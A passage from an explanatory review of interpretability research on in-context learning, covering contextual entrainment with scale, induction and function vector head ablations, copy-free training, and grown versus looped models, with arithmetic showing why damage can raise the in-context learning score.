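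Abilities on the six tasks developed differently as models grew and trained for longer. The disadvantage on rare tokens tended to stabilize with training, and harder versions of a task usually stayed harder. Progress looked abrupt on the easy pattern tasks but was gradual on the complex ones. A constant in-context learning score is compatible with all of these patterns, just as it is with differences in few-shot accuracy.

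### Copying words that don't belong

Language models tend to favor a word just because it has appeared in the context, even if it is irrelevant to the question. *Better and Worse with Scale* (Kukreja, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured how this tendency, called contextual entrainment, changes with model size. It tested seven Cerebras-GPT models with 111 million to 13 billion parameters and repeated the analysis on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion.

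Each test puts a short context containing a wrong answer, the distractor, before a factual prompt such as "The capital of Germany is". Kukreja and colleagues measured how much the context raised the distractor's logit and fitted a power law to this increase, $E(N)=a\,N^b$, where $N$ is the number of parameters. A positive $b$ means the context raises the logit more in larger models.

| Context | Example | $b$, Cerebras-GPT | $b$, Pythia | Effect of a tenfold larger Cerebras-GPT model |
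|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claim | The capital of Germany is Munich. | −0.33 | −0.26 | boost falls by 53% |
| Related fact | The Eiffel Tower is in Paris. | −0.14 | −0.09 | boost falls by 27% |
| Irrelevant sentence | The water is warm. | +0.09 | +0.08 | boost rises by 23% |
| Random word | Calculator. | +0.22 | +0.16 | boost rises by 65% |

From the smallest Cerebras-GPT model to the largest, the boost from a false claim fell from 9.69 to 2.30, while the boost from a random word rose from 0.82 to 1.97. These opposite trends appear in both model families, so they are unlikely to be an accident of one training recipe.

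Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a change in a single logit can mislead. The pattern remains when the distractor's logit is compared with the correct answer's. In the smallest model, a random word raised the distractor's logit by 0.73 more than the correct answer's, which roughly doubles the distractor's odds against the correct answer. In the largest model, the difference was 2.18, which multiplies the odds by about nine. For related facts, the difference shrank from 5.71 in the smallest model to 0.55 in the largest.

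These results are the strongest evidence here that models of different sizes use context differently, but they don't contradict the constant score. The prompts are short enough to fall mostly within the first 50 tokens, which the score leaves out. The distractor is also always wrong, whereas in ordinary text a repeated word is often the right prediction.

These results make it more plausible that opposing trends balance each other. Larger models copy arbitrary words more strongly, which could increase their gain from context on made-up names. Their outputs also change less when the context conflicts with facts learned in training, which could reduce their gain elsewhere. These prompts don't show whether the two trends cancel in ordinary text. Kukreja and colleagues also measured only the models' outputs, so they could not determine whether induction heads or other components are responsible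 for either trend.

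## Experiments that alter or remove attention heads

To find which components produce the in-context learning score, researchers have changed how models are built or trained, or disabled some of their attention heads, and then measured the score again. Comparing the outputs of finished models can't show this. In the smallest models, induction heads account for most of the score. Several of the changes shifted the score without making the model larger, so size alone doesn't determine it.

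### Induction heads in a single layer

A standard one-layer model can't form induction heads, because the key at each position contains no information about the token before it. Olsson and colleagues removed this obstacle with "smeared keys", which blend each position's key with the previous one:

$$\tilde{k}^{h}_{j} = \sigma(\alpha^h)\,k^h_j + \big(1-\sigma(\alpha^h)\big)\,k^h_{j-1}.$$

Here $\alpha^h$ is a single number that head $h$ learns during training, and $\sigma$ converts it to a weight between 0 and 1. When the weight is close to 0, each position has the previous token's key but keeps its own value. In the pattern [A][B] … [A], the second A then matches the key at B's position, and the head copies B.

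Smeared keys add only 12 parameters to the one-layer model, one for each head. With them, the model went through the phase change and its in-context learning score jumped, while an otherwise identical model without them showed no jump. A two-layer model with smeared keys made the jump earlier than its counterpart without them. If induction heads were only one of several major causes of the rise, part of it would probably come early and the rest at the usual time.

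Olsson and colleagues conclude that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large gain from context. However, they tested smeared keys only in models with one or two layers, and smeared keys help any head that needs information about the preceding token. Larger models could still get part of their in-context learning score in other ways.

### Disabling heads in small models

To measure how much each head contributes, Olsson and colleagues ran a model once and recorded where every head attended. They then ran it again with one head's output set to zero and all the attention patterns fixed as recorded. An induction head normally depends on a previous-token head to attend to the right place, but with the patterns fixed, it still attends there when the previous-token head is disabled. The in-context learning score therefore falls mainly when the induction head itself is disabled.

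In small attention-only models, induction heads produced almost all of the in-context learning score from the start of the phase change to the end of training. This result is easier to trust because, apart from a rescaling step, these models' logits are a sum of one term from each head and one term that depends only on the current token. That last term can't use earlier text, so the whole score must come from the heads.

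The evidence is weaker for small models with MLPs. Disabling a head can disrupt an MLP that had adapted to the head's usual output, even if the head did nothing important. An MLP might also use two heads but work well enough with either one, so disabling them one at a time makes both look unimportant. In one of these models, which has six layers, removing one of the induction heads has the opposite effect on the score from removing the others.

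Saldaña Ulloa (2026), in *Reading Without a Reader*, disabled the strongest induction head in each of eight small public models. In two Pythia models and one from Meta's OPT family, this harmed performance on a synthetic copying test significantly more than disabling random heads did, but the effect was weak or not significant in GPT-2 models. Disabling the MLP in the same layer did comparable or greater harm.

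Olsson and colleagues ran no ablations on their full-scale models. The largest has 50 times as many heads as the smallest, and each test takes about 1,000 times as much compute, so testing every head would take roughly 50,000 times as much.

### Why damage can raise the score

The rise in score that came from disabling heads other than induction heads seems paradoxical, but it follows from measuring a difference. If disabling a head increases the loss at position $i$ by $\delta_i$, then

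$$\text{change in score} = (L_{50}+\delta_{50})-(L_{500}+\delta_{500})-(L_{50}-L_{500}) = \delta_{50}-\delta_{500}.$$

Disabling a head raises the in-context learning score whenever it increases the loss more at position 50 than at position 500. Suppose a model's loss is 4.0 nats at position 50 and 3.6 at position 500. If disabling a head adds 0.3 nats at position 50 and 0.2 at position 500, the losses become 4.3 and 3.8. The model is worse at both positions, but its score has risen from 0.4 to 0.5. The loss can increase less at position 500 because copying from earlier text can make up for part of the damage.

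A head can therefore be vital to prediction at position 500 and still contribute nothing to the score, as long as it is equally vital at position 50. The same arithmetic applies when comparing two models.

### Training without a reward for copying

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, changed the training objective instead of the heads. They trained one 1-billion-parameter model in the usual way and another without the loss on any token an induction head could have predicted. A token counted as predictable if it and the token before it had already appeared together, in the same order, earlier in the text. Such tokens made up 31.7% of the training data.

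After 5,000 training steps, the ordinary model could continue a repeated random sequence 93.7% of the time, compared with only 13.3% for the altered model. A third model, which ignored the same number of tokens, chosen at random, reached 93.5%, so having fewer tokens to learn from does not by itself explain the difference.

The altered model's in-context learning score never made the usual jump and seemed to get worse over training. But the model could still learn tasks from examples when the answer wasn't in the prompt, such as naming a country's capital. Its average accuracy on 34 such tasks was 19.5%, compared with 20.6% for the ordinary model. When the researchers also made sure that no example had the same answer as the test question, the altered model scored 22.1% and the ordinary model 15.1%.

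The missing jump probably makes the score look more dependent on induction heads than it is, because this training not only removes the reward for copying but also teaches the model to expect that sequences won't repeat. When a token recurs, the altered model learns from the next token only if it differs from the one that followed before. Six of the ten heads that best matched repeated patterns in this model made the repeated token less likely, compared with two in the ordinary model.

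Şahin and colleagues avoided this problem in another measurement by recalculating the score using only texts in which neither the 50th nor the 500th token could be predicted by induction. On these texts, even the ordinary model showed no sudden jump. This selection has its own bias, because if the 500th token and the one before it haven't appeared together earlier in the text, the 500th token is probably harder than average to predict. That could lower the score, but it wouldn't hide a jump, since the same selection applies throughout training.

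This partial breakdown of the score by token type supports the idea that models share a large gain from repeated names and phrases. The main experiments use only one model size and one training run per objective, but two further runs and a comparison at 2.8 billion parameters showed similar trends.

### Function vector heads and few-shot accuracy

Public models allow ablation studies at larger sizes. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function vector heads, whose output compactly represents the task shown in the prompt. They tested seven Pythia models, four GPT-2 models and Llama 2, which range from 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

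They identify function vector heads by what they do to a prompt with misleading examples:

1. For a task such as giving antonyms, they average a head's output over many prompts with ten correct examples.
2. They shuffle the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer shows the task.
3. They replace the head's output on the shuffled prompt with the average from step 1 and measure how much the probability of the correct answer rises.

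A large rise means that the head's output is enough to convey some of the task without valid examples.

Induction heads and function vector heads are mostly distinct. In seven of the 12 models, the top 2% of heads by induction score had no overlap with the top 2% by function vector score, and in the other five the overlap was 5–15%. But the two scores are correlated. A typical function vector head ranks at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and a typical induction head ranks about as high on the function vector score.

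This correlation could make induction heads look more important for few-shot tasks than they are. Yin and Steinhardt therefore added a control in which they disabled induction heads but spared any in the top 2% for function vectors, and did the reverse when disabling function vector heads. They disabled between 1% and 20% of a model's heads by replacing each head's output with its average, which disturbs the rest of the model less than setting it to zero.

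Few-shot accuracy on 19 tasks depended mainly on function vector heads. Disabling these heads and disabling induction heads had similar effects in the 70-million-parameter model, but the gap between the effects widened with model size. Above 1 billion parameters, disabling induction heads under the exclusion control reduced accuracy about as little as disabling random heads.

In models above 345 million parameters, the in-context learning score depended more on induction heads than on function vector heads, although the difference shrank with model size. In models below 160 million parameters, disabling either kind of head had no clear effect beyond that of disabling random heads. Because the score and few-shot performance behave so differently, Yin and Steinhardt recommend calling the score "token-loss difference" and keeping "in-context learning" for few-shot performance.

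The shrinking lead is hard to interpret. In large models, induction heads may contribute less to the score, or function vector heads may contribute more. Large models may also have more spare induction heads that take over when others are disabled. If the mechanism does shift from one kind of head to the other, the score could still stay constant.

Few-shot accuracy and the in-context learning score also seem to diverge during training. In the Pythia models, few-shot accuracy started to rise when induction heads appeared, at around step 1,000 (about 2 billion tokens), and kept rising throughout training. In the Anthropic models, the score had leveled off by about 5 billion tokens. Function vector heads appeared later in the Pythia models, at around step 16,000 (about 34 billion tokens). Many of them started out as induction heads, but Yin and Steinhardt found no heads that changed in the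 other direction.

### Conflicting results in small models

It is surprising that Yin and Steinhardt found no clear effect on the score in their smallest models, because the 2022 ablations found the strongest effect in small models. Several differences between the experiments might explain this:

- The strongest 2022 results came from models without MLPs, but all 12 of Yin and Steinhardt's models have them.
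- Olsson and colleagues disabled one head at a time and kept the attention patterns fixed. Yin and Steinhardt disabled whole groups of heads.
- The exclusion control spares heads that score highly on both measures, and some of these may be important for the score.
- Yin and Steinhardt replaced each head's output with its average on few-shot prompts, which may be a poor substitute on ordinary text.

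Disabling heads in groups could hide the effect of disabling induction heads in a tiny model. Pythia's 70-million-parameter model has only 48 heads, so disabling 20% of them removes nine or ten, probably including some that are barely induction heads. Disabling those could raise the score, as it did in the 2022 models, and cancel out the fall from disabling the real induction heads. Neither study tests these explanations, so the null result is weak evidence against the 2022 finding.

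### Grown and looped models

*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways to build a model of a given depth. A dense model has separate parameters in every layer from the start. A grown model starts with four layers and repeatedly duplicates its middle four until it reaches full depth, and the copies then train independently. A looped model runs the same block of layers more than once, with the same parameters each time.

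They trained models with nominal sizes of 360 million, 1.7 billion and 3 billion parameters. The main comparison is at 3 billion, where all three models apply 36 layers and were trained on the same 100 billion tokens in the same order. The looped model has only 28 distinct layers and about 2.45 billion parameters.

To reduce noise, Kapl and colleagues averaged the loss over a range of positions at each end:

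$$S = \frac{1}{21}\sum_{i=40}^{60} L_i - \frac{1}{21}\sum_{i=490}^{510} L_i.$$

Both the grown and looped models scored higher than the dense one, but the looped model had a higher loss throughout the text. The grown model also started with a higher loss than the dense model and matched it only at around position 1,000, so its loss was probably still slightly higher at position 500. Both scored higher because their loss exceeded the dense model's by more at position 50 than at position 500. For example, if the dense model's loss falls from 3.00 to 2.70 and the looped model's from 3.08 to 2.73, the looped model scores 0.35 and the dense one only 0.30.

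One possible reason is that the looped model has fewer parameters for storing knowledge, and stored knowledge matters most near the start of a text. Results from much smaller models, which Kapl and colleagues trained to label handwritten characters, are consistent with this. The models could either memorize the labels or use examples in the context. The looped model was worse than a dense model of the same depth at recalling labels but better at using the examples.

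The grown 3-billion-parameter model also has stronger induction heads than the dense one. Ten of its 12 strongest descend from two heads in the original four-layer model. Those two had already become induction heads before the first duplication.

Few-shot accuracy again ranks the models differently than the score does. On nine multiple-choice benchmarks with five examples each, the dense model averaged 61.3%, the grown model 62.9% and the looped model 60.5%. The looped model beat the dense one on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, but its advantage had almost disappeared by eight examples.

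Kapl and colleagues also repeated Yin and Steinhardt's ablations. In all three 3-billion-parameter models, disabling function vector heads lowered few-shot accuracy more than disabling induction heads did, but disabling induction heads lowered the score more. The loss at each position helps explain the difference. With 9% of heads disabled, the increase in loss from disabling function vector heads mostly leveled off after the early tokens, while the increase from disabling induction heads kept growing with position.

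In the dense model, removing function vector heads did more harm even late in the text, but the harm was about the same at positions 50 and 500, so most of it canceled out of the score. The heads that contribute most to the score are therefore not necessarily the ones that matter most for predicting the 500th token.

### Unablated scores by size

To measure an ablation's effect, researchers need a baseline score from each model with all its heads intact. These baselines are the closest thing in the later research to a replication of the 2022 comparison across model sizes. Yin and Steinhardt plot them, as do Kapl and colleagues, but neither paper tabulates them or tests whether they change with size.

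Comparing Kapl and colleagues' three model sizes would in any case be a poor test of whether the amount of in-context learning stays constant, because the models differ in much more than size. The table shows some of the differences between the dense models.

| Nominal size | 360 million | 1.7 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 32 | 24 | 36 |
| Training tokens | 210 billion | 419 billion | 100 billion |
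| Training tokens per parameter | about 580 | about 250 | about 33 |
| Vocabulary (tokens) | 49,152 | 49,152 | 128,256 |
| Context length (tokens) | 2,048 | 2,048 | 4,096 |

The 3-billion-parameter model also trained on a different mix of data. It has a larger vocabulary, so its tokens tend to cover more text. As a result, 500 tokens are not the same amount of text for every model, and values in nats per token are not quite comparable between models.

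The scores of all three 3-billion-parameter models fell during training, as their predictions improved more at the early positions than at the later ones. In the 2022 result, the score stayed flat after the phase change. The cause of this difference isn't clear, but the final score of these models evidently depends on when training stops, so a difference between the three sizes could come from their different amounts of training. Kapl and colleagues also trained only one model of each type at each size.

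The seven Pythia models in Yin and Steinhardt's study, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, make a much better comparison because they share a tokenizer and training data. GPT-2 and Llama 2 differ in both, so including them would mix the effect of size with other differences. Yin and Steinhardt measured the score on 10,000 texts from the Pile, the collection that the Pythia models trained on.

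Even the Pythia comparison uses only one training run per size, and the loss at two single positions is noisier than Kapl and colleagues' averages. The numbers of layers and heads also don't rise steadily with model size. The 1-billion-parameter model has 16 layers and 128 heads, while the 410-million-parameter model has 24 layers and 384 heads.
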